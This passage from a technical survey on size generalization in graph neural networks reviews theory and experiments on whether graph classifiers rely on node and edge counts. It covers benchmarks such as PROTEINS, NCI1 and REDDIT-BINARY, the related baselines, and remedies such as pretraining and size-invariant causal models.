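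Two further results support it. When Yehudai and colleagues kept the test graphs at 100 nodes and varied $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was lowest at 0.15, so degrees that were too low also increased the error. Networks trained on large graphs also failed on small ones. On 50-node graphs, the error was about 300 times higher after training on graphs of 190 to 200 nodes than after training on graphs of 90 to 100, if the table uses base-10 logarithms, as the paper's main plots do.

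The errors at $p=0.3$ also vary so much between runs that their standard deviation exceeds their mean in all eight cases. As with the size shifts that Chen and colleagues tested, this suggests that training left the network's behaviour undetermined, in this case at high degrees, and that the runs did not all learn the same count rule. Adding a single labelled 100-node graph to the training data was enough to lower the squared error in edge counting from 1.9 million to 679, and adding ten lowered it to 43.

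An experiment with preferential attachment, the growth rule used to generate the base graphs in BA-2Motif, provides evidence against a size shortcut. Each new node adds exactly four edges, so the number of edges is close to $4n$ at any size, and a network that counted nodes and multiplied by four would do well on graphs of any size. Yet networks with two or three layers, trained to count edges on graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, got worse as the graphs grew to 500 nodes, so they hadn't learned that rule. The average degree stays near 8 in these graphs, but the best-connected nodes gain more and more neighbours.

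### Where the explanation falls short

The theorem only distinguishes patterns that occur in training from patterns that don't, which is too crude to explain the experiments. In a random graph with 45 nodes and $p = 0.3$, three steps from any node reach practically the whole graph. A node's 3-pattern is so detailed that it almost certainly won't occur in another graph. A new graph of a size seen in training therefore consists almost entirely of unseen 3-patterns, yet the three-layer networks had almost no error on such graphs. The error must depend on how far a pattern is from those seen in training.

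Matching degrees across graph sizes doesn't always help enough. In another task, the networks predict the size of the largest clique, a set of nodes that are all neighbours of each other. The graphs consist of random points in a square, with an edge between any two points closer than some radius. When the number of points rose to 100 and the radius stayed the same, a three-layer network had a squared error of 2,325. With a smaller radius that kept the average degree about constant, the error fell to 119. The predictions were still off by about 11 nodes, in graphs where a node has only about ten neighbours, so they were of little use. GIN also fails on GraphUniverse, even though average degree there doesn't depend on size.

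### Learning from unlabelled large graphs

If unfamiliar neighbourhoods are the problem, a network could be trained on them in advance. Yehudai and colleagues do this with a method that needs the large graphs but not their labels.

The method turns each node's $d$-pattern into a tree. The node is the root, its neighbours form the next layer, their neighbours form the layer after that, and so on, so the same node can appear more than once. The network learns to predict how many nodes of each kind every layer contains. For the node T in the first example, before the fifth node is added, the layers have 1, 1, 3 and 5 nodes. The method is self-supervised because these numbers come directly from the graph and need no manual labelling.

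The network first trains on this task with both small and large graphs. Its message-passing layers are then frozen, and a new final part learns the real task from labelled small graphs. The table shows percentage accuracy on seven datasets, after training on the smaller half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. NCI1, NCI109, PROTEINS and DD come from molecular biology, and the others are social networks. The second column gives the total variation distance between the 2-patterns of small and large graphs, calculated from the most common patterns, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common class among the large graphs, calculated from the paper's class counts.

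| Dataset | Pattern distance | Ordinary training | With pretraining | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1.00 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 65.0 |
| Twitch | 1.00 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.99 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 55.6 |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 76.0 | 84.7 | 90.2 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 80.8 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 78.6 |
| DD | 0.15 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 63.5 | 67.5 | 72.6 |

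Pretraining on the tree task raised the average by 4 points. Other self-supervised tasks on the same graphs, such as filling in hidden node features, lowered it to between 57% and 61%, so exposure to large graphs alone doesn't explain the gain. Learning the tree task and the real task at the same time gave 63.6%, about the same as ordinary training.

Always predicting the majority class among the large graphs beats the remedy on five of the seven datasets. The comparison isn't fair, since this constant answer requires knowing which class that is, but it shows how much accuracy depends on class balance here. In all seven datasets, the majority class among the small graphs is the minority class among the large graphs. Predicting the small graphs' minority class more often therefore tends to raise accuracy, as on DD-200. The paper doesn't report MCC, which could help show whether this happened.

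The pattern distance doesn't predict the failures well either. Models trained the ordinary way lose about 9 points between small and large graphs on Twitch, where the patterns don't overlap at all, and about as much on NCI1 and NCI109, where they mostly overlap. They lose nothing on PROTEINS. Class balance may be obscuring a clearer relationship.

On eight further molecular tasks, pretraining averaged 70.9% and ordinary training averaged 71.9%. Yehudai and colleagues call this inconclusive because their method can't use bond features and they also left out atom features. In the synthetic tasks, pretraining greatly reduced the student-teacher errors but didn't help with counting edges or predicting degrees.

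### When outputs converge as graphs grow

In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) study when a network must behave consistently across graph sizes. They first decide which graphs of different sizes to treat as equivalent. Suppose we replace every node of a graph with two copies, and join two copies whenever their original nodes were neighbours. The new graph has twice as many nodes, but three nodes picked at random are as likely to form a triangle as before. The two graphs are therefore equivalent for any task that depends only on such proportions.

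A network is called transferable if it gives equivalent graphs the same output (compatibility) and a small change in the graph changes the output only a little (continuity). Changes are measured by a distance between graphs of any size, so a growing sequence of graphs can approach a limit. This limit is called a graphon, a function that gives the chance of an edge between any two types of node. If the graph with $n$ nodes lies within $R(n)$ of the limit and the network's rate of change is bounded, a transferable network's outputs at sizes $n$ and $m$ differ by at most a constant times $R(n) + R(m)$. Both terms shrink as the graphs grow, so the output converges.

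A sum readout violates compatibility, because duplicating the nodes doubles the total. A mean is both compatible and continuous. A maximum is compatible, but it is continuous only under a stricter notion of distance that accounts for every extreme value. Levin and colleagues demonstrate this with untrained networks on sets of random numbers from a normal distribution. As the sets grow, the outputs diverge with a sum or a maximum and converge with a mean.

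The random graphs with fixed $p$, on which the summing networks failed badly, are an easy case for this theory because they all approach the same graphon, with the constant value $p$. A network that divides each sum over neighbours by $n$ receives about 0.3 whether the graph has 50 nodes or 5,000. The summing networks did well on graphs with constant expected degree, but there the sum divided by $n$ goes to zero as the graph grows, and the limit is an empty graph. The normalised network still converges, but only because the effect of the edges vanishes. Molecules also have roughly constant degree, since an atom has only a few bonds however large the molecule is, so this version of the theory is of little use for them.

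Levin and colleagues also bound the gap between the average loss on training graphs of size $n$ and the expected loss in the limit of infinite size. The bound shrinks as the training graphs increase in number and size. It assumes that graphs of all sizes, with their labels, are samples from one distribution of limit objects, and that the loss is bounded and changes gradually with the output. The bound can apply to a loss on a graph classifier's score, but not to its accuracy, because a tiny change in the score can flip the predicted label. Their graph experiment is a regression task.

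An output can converge and still be wrong. In that experiment, the task was to predict a weighted triangle density, and an ordinary message-passing GNN did poorly because it can't express the target, even though it is provably transferable. A shortcut can be transferable too. A classifier that uses only the share of possible edges that are present passes both conditions, and its output will converge even if the label depends on a motif. The bound avoids this problem by assuming that the link between graph and label doesn't change with size.

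Maehara and NT state their theory for graph classification, though the functions they analyse output real numbers. They consider networks that use only a fixed number of randomly sampled neighbourhoods, whatever the size of the graph. Some properties, such as the triangle density, can be estimated this way to any desired accuracy, but the number of nodes, the maximum degree and connectivity can't. Every property that can be estimated this way can also, in principle, be learned from small graphs, meaning that some algorithm using only graphs up to a certain size approximates it on all graphs.

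This seems to protect against size shortcuts by design, though only weakly for small graphs. Two random draws hit the same node with probability $1/n$, so repeated nodes in the sample reveal whether a graph has 10 nodes or 20. The training guarantee is also weak, because it requires a single rule that fits both small and large graphs, and a number of training graphs that grows triple-exponentially in the inverse of the permitted error.

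### Which rules a finite training set can teach

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give conditions under which finitely many training graphs are enough for a network to generalise to graphs of all sizes. Suppose every possible input lies within a distance $r$ of some training example, and neither the target nor the network changes faster than a known rate. The error on a new input is then at most the error on the nearest training example plus the most that the network's output and the target can each change between the two inputs. With rates of 2, $r = 0.01$ and a training error of 0.01, the error is at most 0.05 for graphs of any size.

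The argument requires a distance under which finitely many examples can cover graphs of unlimited size. Wittig and colleagues prove that such a distance exists for networks that combine neighbours by a mean, a maximum, a minimum or a sum divided by the number of nodes. They also prove that none exists for plain sums if degrees are unlimited. In complete graphs, where all nodes are neighbours, the degree grows with the number of nodes. Because a network using plain sums can output the degree, these graphs stay at least a minimum distance apart, and no finite set comes close to all of them.

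This theorem gives no guarantee for GIN on graphs of unlimited degree, because GIN can output degrees. GIN may still be able to learn on such graphs, but this argument doesn't show that it can. The same reasoning suggests that limiting the degrees isn't enough for a guarantee when classifying whole graphs with a sum readout, because the readout can output the number of nodes.

The results cover the approximation of numerical properties of whole graphs and single nodes, but not classification. They assume a carefully constructed training set and a penalty that limits the network's rate of change. The guarantee applies once training reaches a low enough loss, but Wittig and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent reaches it.

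Experiments suggest that a network can stay accurate on larger graphs even when neighbourhoods grow, at least for finding shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly sets each node's distance from a marked source to the smallest value of a neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. A specially constructed training set of $K+1$ path graphs is enough to learn $K$ such steps. Networks with two or three layers that combine neighbours by a minimum had errors of about 0.003 on random graphs with 64 nodes. The errors didn't rise at 1,024 nodes, whether the average degree grew with size or stayed constant. Larger neighbourhoods are evidently much less of a problem when the network takes a minimum over them instead of a sum.

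Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, study GNNs that give every node a random number as a feature. The random numbers let a GNN distinguish graphs that it otherwise couldn't, such as a six-node ring and two separate triangles. At any single graph size, these networks can approximate every property of a graph. But Nerem and colleagues construct a yes-or-no property that no such network can approximate at all sizes if the network's sensitivity to small changes in node features has a bound that doesn't depend on graph size. Standard networks that average over the nodes in the readout meet this condition if they combine neighbours by a mean, a maximum or a normalised sum. Those that use plain sums meet it only if node degrees are bounded.

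This result is relevant to graph classification because the property is a binary label. Success at each size separately doesn't guarantee that one stable rule works for all sizes. However, the graphs in the proof are contrived combinations of many copies of the six-node ring and the two triangles, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary datasets contain such cases.

### How many training examples it takes

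In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) compare the number of examples needed for familiar sizes with the number needed for all larger sizes. They write the target as a weighted combination of patterns, such as the frequencies of small subgraphs, and assume that the same weights apply at every size. The difficulty of the task depends on how quickly the weights shrink as the patterns become more complicated.

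If the share of the target beyond complexity $k$ shrinks as a power of $k$, the error at familiar sizes falls as a power of the number of examples $N$, but the error across all sizes falls only as a power of $\log N$. If that error is proportional to $1/\log N$, for example, halving it requires squaring $N$, such as from a thousand to a million.

The reason is that the number of graph patterns grows roughly as $k^k$. With $N$ examples, a learner can estimate the weights of at most about $N$ patterns, so $k$ rises only as $\log N / \log\log N$, and all more complicated patterns add to the error. If the weights shrink faster than exponentially in $k$, the contribution of those patterns becomes negligible and the error again falls as a power of $N$.

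The contrast is smaller at realistic sample sizes than these rates suggest. For graphs with $d$ nodes and one feature channel, the error at familiar sizes falls as $N^{-\tau/(\tau+d^2)}$, where $\tau$ describes how fast the weights shrink. With $\tau=2$ and 20 nodes, the exponent is about −0.005, so a million examples reduce the error by only 7%. The logarithmic rate for all sizes, $(\log N/\log\log N)^{-2}$, is about 0.04 for a million examples. These figures ignore constants, but they suggest that the advantage of familiar sizes appears only with astronomically many examples.

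Tahmasebi and Weber study regression and density estimation, not classification. Their graphs have a continuous value for every pair of nodes, with independent normal values as the reference case. This is very different from a molecule, where each bond is either present or absent. They also exclude concept shift by assuming exactly the same rule at every size.

### When the answer depends on more distant nodes

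A network can also fail on larger graphs when all the neighbourhoods within its reach are familiar. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, study tasks in which the relevant information lies farther away as graphs grow. One of their examples is a ring in which every node holds a random number, and the target for each node is the scaled sum of all numbers within $R$ steps. A network that reaches only $k$ steps, with $k < R$, must have an average squared error of at least

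$$1 - \frac{2k+1}{2R+1}$$

relative to the variance of the target. With three layers, the error can be zero if $R=3$, but it is at least 0.67 if $R=10$. Every node still has two neighbours with the same kind of features, so there is no unfamiliar pattern to blame and no count rule either. Retraining on large rings doesn't help as long as the network has only three layers.

The remedy, which the paper calls looping, is to learn one update step and repeat it more often on larger graphs. This works if the target comes from repeating a single local step and the network has learned that step accurately. A network can be accurate after three steps without having learned the right step, and its errors may then build up over ten steps. Some tasks don't need the extra steps. In a smoothing process where each repetition halves the influence of the previous state, stopping after three steps leaves an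 average squared error of at most 1/64, however many steps the full process has.

Wang and colleagues correct errors that build up by freezing the learned step and training a small controller to adjust the node vectors between repetitions. The controller receives the graph's size as an input, so the method uses size intentionally. It also needs some labelled graphs of intermediate size, which a strict small-to-large split doesn't provide. The theory covers targets for single nodes, and the tests are on synthetic tasks and chip placement. Applying the method to graph classification would require a readout, and a sum or maximum over more nodes could bring back the problems that looping avoids.

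## What node and edge counts predict on standard molecular and social datasets

Researchers built the link between size and label into the motif graphs. For real molecules, proteins and discussion threads, they have to measure it, and a good first step is to test how well a classifier does without the edges.

### Baselines that ignore the edges

In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) compared five GNNs with such a structure-agnostic baseline on nine standard datasets. They split each dataset into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and chose all settings using only the other nine parts. For DD, PROTEINS and NCI1, the baseline sums all nodes' feature vectors and passes the total to a small neural network. For ENZYMES and the social datasets, it first passes each node's features through a layer separately, then sums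 the results. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Baseline | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | enzyme or not | 78.4 | 76.6 (DGCNN) |
| PROTEINS | enzyme or not | 75.8 | 73.7 (DiffPool) |
| ENZYMES | six classes of enzyme | 65.2 | 59.6 (GIN) |
| NCI1 | active against cancer cells or not | 69.8 | 80.0 (GIN) |

No GNN beat the baseline on the three protein datasets. The baseline led by 2 to 6 points, which is about as much as the results varied between the ten parts, so it is safer to conclude that the GNNs gained nothing from the edges than that the edges harmed them. On NCI1, all five GNNs beat the baseline by at least 6 points.

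Errica and colleagues also infer how much structure matters on NCI1 from training accuracy. A baseline with 10,000 hidden units and no regularisation fitted only about 67% of the training molecules, while GIN fitted nearly all of them. But the ordinary baseline classifies 69.8% of unseen molecules correctly, so 67% can't be the most that atom counts allow, and the oversized network probably trained badly.

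The baseline ignores edges, but it does not ignore size. Each atom in NCI1 has a one-hot feature vector that gives its element. If we leave out the hydrogens, ethanol has two carbons and one oxygen, so its vectors add up to (2, 1). Dimethyl ether has the same atoms in a different arrangement and gets the same total, so the baseline can't tell the two apart. Propanol gets (3, 1). Adding up the entries of any such total gives the number of atoms:

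$$\sum_{v} x_v = (c_1, \dots, c_k), \qquad c_1 + \dots + c_k = n$$

where $c_i$ is the number of atoms of element $i$. A linear layer with equal weights therefore recovers $n$ exactly. The baseline's 78.4% on DD could come from the size of the proteins, from the mix of their building blocks, or from both.

### Threads and collaborations without node features

The nodes in the social datasets have no features. IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI contain networks of actors who appeared in films together, labelled by genre. REDDIT-BINARY contains discussion threads labelled by kind of forum, and REDDIT-5K contains threads labelled by the forum they came from. COLLAB contains the physicists' networks that Knyazev and colleagues also split by size. In one version of the experiment, Errica and colleagues gave every node the same feature.

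This makes their baseline a node-count-only classifier, although they don't describe it that way. The first layer turns every node into the same vector $h$, so the sum over the graph is $n h$, and only $n$ varies from graph to graph. A later study, *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026), also has an input that can reduce to node count. That input is the sum of node features, and in datasets without features every node gets a 1. The classifier is XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

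The table compares these scores with those of the GNNs and includes the results when Errica and colleagues gave each node its degree as a feature. "Constant answer" is the approximate accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

| Dataset | Constant answer | Node count, small network | Node count, boosted trees | Best GNN | Degrees without edges | Best GNN with degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
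| IMDB-BINARY | 50 | 50.7 | 56.1 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 33 | 36.1 | – | 47.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 50 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 89.9 |
| REDDIT-5K | 20 | 35.1 | – | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.1 |
| COLLAB | 52 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 75.6 |

The number of nodes predicts the class well on the two Reddit datasets but only weakly on the other three. The trees do better than the small network, perhaps because they can split the range of sizes into many intervals and assign a separate prediction to each.

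One of the five GNNs, DGCNN, seems to have been predicting from the node count on all these datasets. With constant features it scored 53.3%, 38.6%, 77.1%, 35.7% and 57.4%, in the order of the table, each within 3 points of a node-count score. Its design would explain this. Like the graph attention network on BA-2Motif, DGCNN averages over neighbourhoods and can't detect degrees if all nodes start with the same features. Its readout keeps a fixed number of nodes and pads smaller graphs with zeros, so the number of zeros reveals the size. If this is right, its 77% on REDDIT-BINARY came from thread length alone. DGCNN didn't use size in place of a better available cue, though, because size was all it could detect.

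Adding node degrees as input features raised the baseline by 10 to 20 points. DGCNN gained a similar amount on most of the datasets, but GIN gained at most 6 points and lost a fraction of a point on COLLAB. Errica and colleagues point out that most GNNs can compute degrees from the graph. Most of the networks also needed about one fewer layer when degrees were provided. With degrees, the baseline beat every GNN on IMDB-MULTI and came within half a point of the best one on IMDB-BINARY.

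This gain can't be credited to the number of edges alone, because the baseline transforms each degree before adding. Besides recovering the edge count (the degrees sum to $2m$), it can count the nodes with exactly one neighbour or give extra weight to hubs. A thread in which everyone answers the first post can have the same node and edge counts as a thread with a long back-and-forth between pairs, but a very different list of degrees. The 82.2% on REDDIT-BINARY is therefore a score for the whole list of degrees. Using only $n$ and $m$ could achieve at least 72%, but the upper limit is unknown.

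### Size and composition in NCI1 and PROTEINS

In *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines*, Khanna, Gökmen and colleagues (2025) report scores for the node count alone on datasets with node features. They were studying contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same graph and different vectors to different graphs. A linear classifier then predicts the labels from the vectors. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of classifier seven numbers per graph: the node count, the mean degree and a five-bin histogram of degrees. They also tested each of these inputs separately. A linear classifier that sees only the node count can only pick a threshold and assign every graph above it to one class.

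*Graph Label Alignment* (Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that predicts the label from the mean of the node features. Because a mean discards the number of nodes, this score shows how well composition predicts the label without size. The table collects these results, as accuracies in percent, for the two datasets where all of them are available.

| Input | NCI1 | PROTEINS | Study |
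|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.2 | 59.5 | Khanna and colleagues |
| Mean degree | 55.9 | 60.7 | Khanna and colleagues |
| Mean of node features | 59.8 | 64.0 | Akula and colleagues |
| Node count | 62.7 | 71.8 | Khanna and colleagues |
| Node count, mean degree and histogram | 68.5 | 73.8 | Khanna and colleagues |
| Sum of node features | 69.8 | 75.8 | Errica and colleagues |
| Best GNN | 80.0 | 73.7 | Errica and colleagues |

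On PROTEINS, a single threshold on the number of nodes classifies 71.8% of proteins correctly, which is 12 points better than guessing and 2 points below the best GNN. Size is therefore a strong cue in this dataset, which also explains why the majority class reversed between small and large proteins in Yehudai and colleagues' split.

On NCI1, a threshold on the node count is also about 13 points better than guessing, but GIN is 30 points better. Even if GIN made full use of size, that could account for less than half of its improvement over guessing.

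On both datasets, composition alone does worse than size alone, and the sum, which carries both, does better than either. This suggests that much of the structure-agnostic baseline's accuracy comes from the node count. The studies used different classifiers, so the exact gaps mean little. The GNNs show a similar pattern. With a mean readout, the four that Akula and colleagues tested score 67% to 69% on PROTEINS and 65% to 69% on NCI1, below all five GNNs in the older study. But those five differ from the four in much more than the readout, and using a mean changes more than whether $n$ is available to the classifier, so this is only weak evidence that the older GNNs had been using size.

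A GNN with 73.7% accuracy and a size threshold with 71.8% may still misclassify largely different proteins. Comparing their errors would help show whether the GNN uses more than size, and testing it on enzymes and non-enzymes matched for size would help more.

Khanna and colleagues tested seven datasets, and on all of them except NCI1, accuracy from the seven numbers was within a few points of most contrastive methods. On REDDIT-BINARY it was 87.7%, compared with 82.5% to 89.5% for the contrastive methods and 76.9% for an untrained GIN. The histogram alone accounts for most of the accuracy in the two cases shown above, reaching 68.2% on NCI1 and 73.8% on PROTEINS. If its bins hold raw counts, they add up to the number of nodes, so the histogram already includes the graph's size.

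The number of training graphs also matters. On molecules labelled by HIV inhibition, the seven numbers matched a contrastive network when there were fewer than about 4,000 training molecules. With more, the network did better, but its lead levelled off at about 2 points of AUC. Most of the older benchmarks are smaller than this. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so each of its ten test parts contains about 19, and one molecule changes the accuracy on a part by about 5 points. There may be too few examples for a network that recognises the relevant chemistry to show an advantage over simple counts.

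### Twenty-six datasets and about thirty invariants

Von Moos and colleagues extend the comparison to 26 datasets. They describe each graph by about thirty graph invariants, quantities that don't depend on how the nodes are numbered. These include the node and edge counts, the longest of the shortest paths between nodes, the share of closed triangles, spectral values and several indices from chemistry. They also include the circuit rank, which is $m - n + 1$ for a connected graph and is essentially the quantity that separates houses from cycles in BA-2Motif.

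They train boosted trees on four kinds of input and several combinations of them. The first is the sum of node features. The second, which they call "agg", imitates message passing without learned weights. It repeatedly replaces each node's features with the sum of its neighbours' features and adds up the results over the graph after every round. The other two are the full set of invariants and a subset of four or five that distinguishes difficult pairs of graphs just as well.

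When every node has the feature 1, the first two of these sums are $n$ and $2m$, as in the derivation for GIN. The third is $\sum_v d_v^2$, where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$. This sum grows when some nodes have many more neighbours than others.

| Dataset | Sum of features | Message-passing sums | All invariants | Message-passing sums and all invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 69.7 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
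| PROTEINS | 76.6 | 76.7 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 56.1 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 77.8 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| COLLAB | 58.7 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 79.9 |

The last column equals or exceeds the best GNN from Errica and colleagues on four of the five datasets and trails it by a tenth of a point on IMDB-BINARY. Von Moos and colleagues also compare this combination with published results for newer architectures. It was not significantly worse than the best method on any of three groups of benchmarks, but scores differ by 3 or 4 points between test parts, so a real gap of a point or two could easily go undetected. They report that the trees finish all 150 rounds of tuning in no more time than a GIN needs for one. Some of the published GNNs may therefore look weak because tuning them as thoroughly would have taken too long.

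The message-passing sums improve on the plain sum of features by a tenth of a point on PROTEINS and by almost 9 points on NCI1. This agrees with the earlier comparison, even though the classifier is quite different.

The results can't show how much of the accuracy comes from size. The invariants include $n$ and $m$, and many of the others grow with the graph. For example, the Wiener index, which is the sum of the distances between all pairs of nodes, is 165 for a path of 10 nodes and 1,330 for a path of 20. Leaving out the two counts would therefore remove little of the size information available to the trees. Testing $n$ and $m$ as the only inputs would be more informative, but the study's eight combinations don't include that test. Khanna and colleagues come close by using node count and mean degree, which together determine $m$, but they test these two only separately or together with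 the histogram.

### Matching graphs on size

The same study controls for size in another experiment. To test whether datasets differ in structure, Von Moos and colleagues trained boosted trees to identify which dataset a graph came from. Size makes this task too easy. With 1,000 graphs from each of the 26 datasets, the trees were right 55.9% of the time using only the number of nodes, the number of edges and the second degree moment (the mean of the squared degrees), compared with 4% for guessing. Using nearly all the invariants raised accuracy only to 61.2%.

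To remove these cues, they compared molecular datasets two at a time and kept only graphs they could pair with a graph in the other dataset that had exactly the same three values. Matching the second degree moment separates some graphs of the same size. For example, a path and a star with four nodes each both have three edges, but their squared degrees add up to 10 and 12, so they would not be paired. Paired graphs also have the same mean degree and density, since these follow from $n$ and $m$.

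On the matched molecules, the invariants still predicted the source more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 58% for HIV against PCBA, two large general collections, and between 66% and 74% for most other pairs. It rose to 86% to 89% for pairs that included BACE, a collection of candidate inhibitors for a single enzyme. Chemists working on one target tend to vary the same few skeletons, which would make such molecules easy to recognise at any size.

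These scores measure how well a classifier identifies the dataset a molecule came from, not how well it predicts the molecule's task label. Even if a classifier can distinguish BACE molecules from HIV molecules of equal size, it may not be possible to predict which BACE molecules inhibit the enzyme without using their size. The experiment shows that molecules with the same counts still differ in ways a classifier can detect, but it doesn't show whether those differences are related to the labels.

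Applying the sampling method to the two classes of one dataset would answer that question. This looks feasible for NCI1, which has about 2,000 molecules per class. Matching produced 400 molecules each from BACE and BBBP, which have 1,513 and 2,039 molecules, even though BACE molecules are 10 atoms larger on average. PROTEINS would be harder, because it has only 1,113 graphs and their edge counts vary much more for a given number of nodes. It would probably require matching on $n$ and $m$ alone, or within a node or two.

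### Structure alone, features alone and the Twins

Akula and colleagues measure how well simple classifiers predict the label from structure alone and from features alone. The feature score uses the mean of the node features, as above. The structure score uses 48 numbers, including the node and edge counts, the density, the spread of degrees and eight eigenvalues. Each score is an average over two standard classifiers.

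They report a correlation of 0.935 between the structure score and the accuracy of a graph convolutional network over 19 datasets, and conclude that these simple cues explain much of what makes a benchmark easy. The number of classes inflates this correlation. The datasets have between 2 and 100 classes, and both the score and the network's accuracy are bound to be lower when there are more classes. Among the 12 datasets with two classes, the correlation in the published figures is 0.65. It drops to 0.14 without AIDS, a collection of molecules on which the score and the accuracy are both above 98%.

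A network may also fail to use an available cue, as on REDDIT-BINARY. Structure alone predicts the label for 89% of the threads, and node count alone for over 70%, yet GraphSAGE, a graph attention network and the graph transformer GPS all score about 50%. The dataset has no node features and all three networks end with a mean readout, so averaging over identical nodes could well have erased the differences between threads. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same GraphSAGE reaches 79% on COLLAB, which also has no node features.

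Akula and colleagues also built a dataset, called Twins, in which neither kind of cue exists. They start from a random graph of 100 nodes and make several copies with the same edges. Every copy contains the same three types of node in equal numbers. In one copy, the types are placed at random. In another, they depend on each node's role in the graph. For example, the nodes with the highest PageRank (a measure of centrality) get the first type, those in the middle get the second, and the rest get the third. Each copy is its own class. Node counts, edge counts, degrees and feature totals are identical across the classes, so a size shortcut is impossible.

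All five networks that Akula and colleagues tried failed, scoring between 43% and 50% with two classes and between 28% and 33% with three. The researchers conclude that the readout tends to lose the connection between a node's features and its place in the graph.

For the PageRank version, at least, the readout doesn't have to lose it. If each node passes its features $x_v$ to its neighbours and the network then adds everything up, every node's features count once per neighbour:

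$$\sum_v \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u = \sum_v d_v\, x_v$$

In an undirected graph, PageRank is closely related to degree. When the first type sits on the nodes with the highest PageRank, the total from summing over neighbours contains much more of the first type than of the third, while random placement gives roughly equal amounts. One layer of summing should therefore be enough to distinguish the two placements, unless the features are very noisy. GIN sums in this way, but it was not among the five networks. The networks that average over neighbours retain a weaker version of the same signal, so training probably contributes to their failure too.

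The way the data were split may have contributed. The structure-only and feature-only classifiers score 27% and 25% on the two-class task, far below the 50% expected from guessing, although Akula and colleagues describe such scores as near chance. The scores are probably this low because one twin was often in the training set and the other in the test set. These classifiers cannot distinguish the twins, which have opposite labels, so a classifier that memorizes the first gets the second wrong. Keeping twins on the same side of the split would avoid this. With that change, and a network that succeeds, Twins would be a good test, because a high score could only come from combining features with structure.

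### When size is part of the label

QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed physical properties, is the clearest case where using size is legitimate, although the task is to predict a number rather than a class. Most of a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero, one of the properties in QM9, comes from its individual atoms, and the bonds change it comparatively little. A model can therefore predict most of this energy from the number of atoms of each element.

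In the experiments of von Moos and colleagues, boosted trees given only the summed features had an average error of 0.76 electronvolts on this property. With only the invariants, which don't reveal the elements, the error was 255 electronvolts. Adding the invariants to the summed features raised the error from 0.76 to 2.20. Treating the atom count as a shortcut and removing it would remove information needed to predict this property correctly.

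Size can also influence a label without defining it. BBBP records whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain, which small molecules generally do more easily. A chemist would want a classifier to consider size along with other properties. Using size would be a mistake only if the classifier relied on it so heavily that it missed a large molecule whose structure lets it through.

The link between size and label is more ambiguous in REDDIT-BINARY, where the task is to distinguish threads in question-and-answer forums from threads in discussion forums. A question may need only a few replies from experts, while a debate can draw in hundreds of people, so the type of forum does affect thread length. But length also depends on how popular the forum is and how long the thread had been open when someone saved it, which makes size an unreliable predictor. For example, a threshold learned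 from finished threads would misclassify debates that began an hour ago.

It's hard to say why size helps separate enzymes from non-enzymes. An enzyme has to be large enough to hold its active site in the right shape, which could tie size to function. The datasets may also contain many small non-enzymes because small proteins are easier to study. A link that comes from this selection might not hold in a new dataset, whereas one that comes from function would.

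When a GNN only equals a structure-agnostic baseline, Errica and colleagues say that either the task doesn't need the edges or the network has failed to exploit them. They say that expertise in the subject can settle whether the task needs the edges, but that a failure of the network is harder to assess. For the protein datasets they lean towards a failure of the networks, because chemists have long known that structure correlates with the properties of molecules. That doesn't quite follow, since the relevant structure may be missing from the graphs. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about molecular datasets in general in *Position*, a paper that calls for better benchmarks. A flat diagram of atoms and bonds leaves out their arrangement in space, which often decides how a molecule behaves. If the graph doesn't contain the true cause, size may be among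 the best evidence left, so a network that uses it may not have ignored anything more useful.

There is also evidence that GNNs use the graph when they would do better to ignore it. According to the position paper, *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2024) found settings where message-passing networks overfit to accidental patterns in the edges, while models that saw only the set of node features generalised better. The QM9 result above is similar, although it concerns boosted trees, which used the invariants when ignoring them would have kept the error at 0.76. So even if size is a legitimate cue on some tasks, we can't assume that a network uses it only on those tasks. A network that picks up irrelevant patterns in the edges could also pick up the number of edges, or the average degree, on a task where neither matters.

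Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report the score of a well-tuned model that is given only the node features, or a graph whose edges depend only on the similarity of those features. This baseline shows whether the original edges improve the score. Measuring the effect of size would require two versions of it, one that sums over the nodes and one that takes the mean. On PROTEINS, the sum reaches 76% and the mean 64%, and the choice between them affects the score more than whether the model uses the edges.

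## A causal model that treats size as irrelevant

Anyone who builds a classifier for a dataset such as PROTEINS has to decide whether a graph's size is part of what its label means. In *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations*, Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro (2021) assume a causal model in which size has no influence on the label, and derive from it which graph features a classifier can use at any size.

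### A hidden rule and an environment

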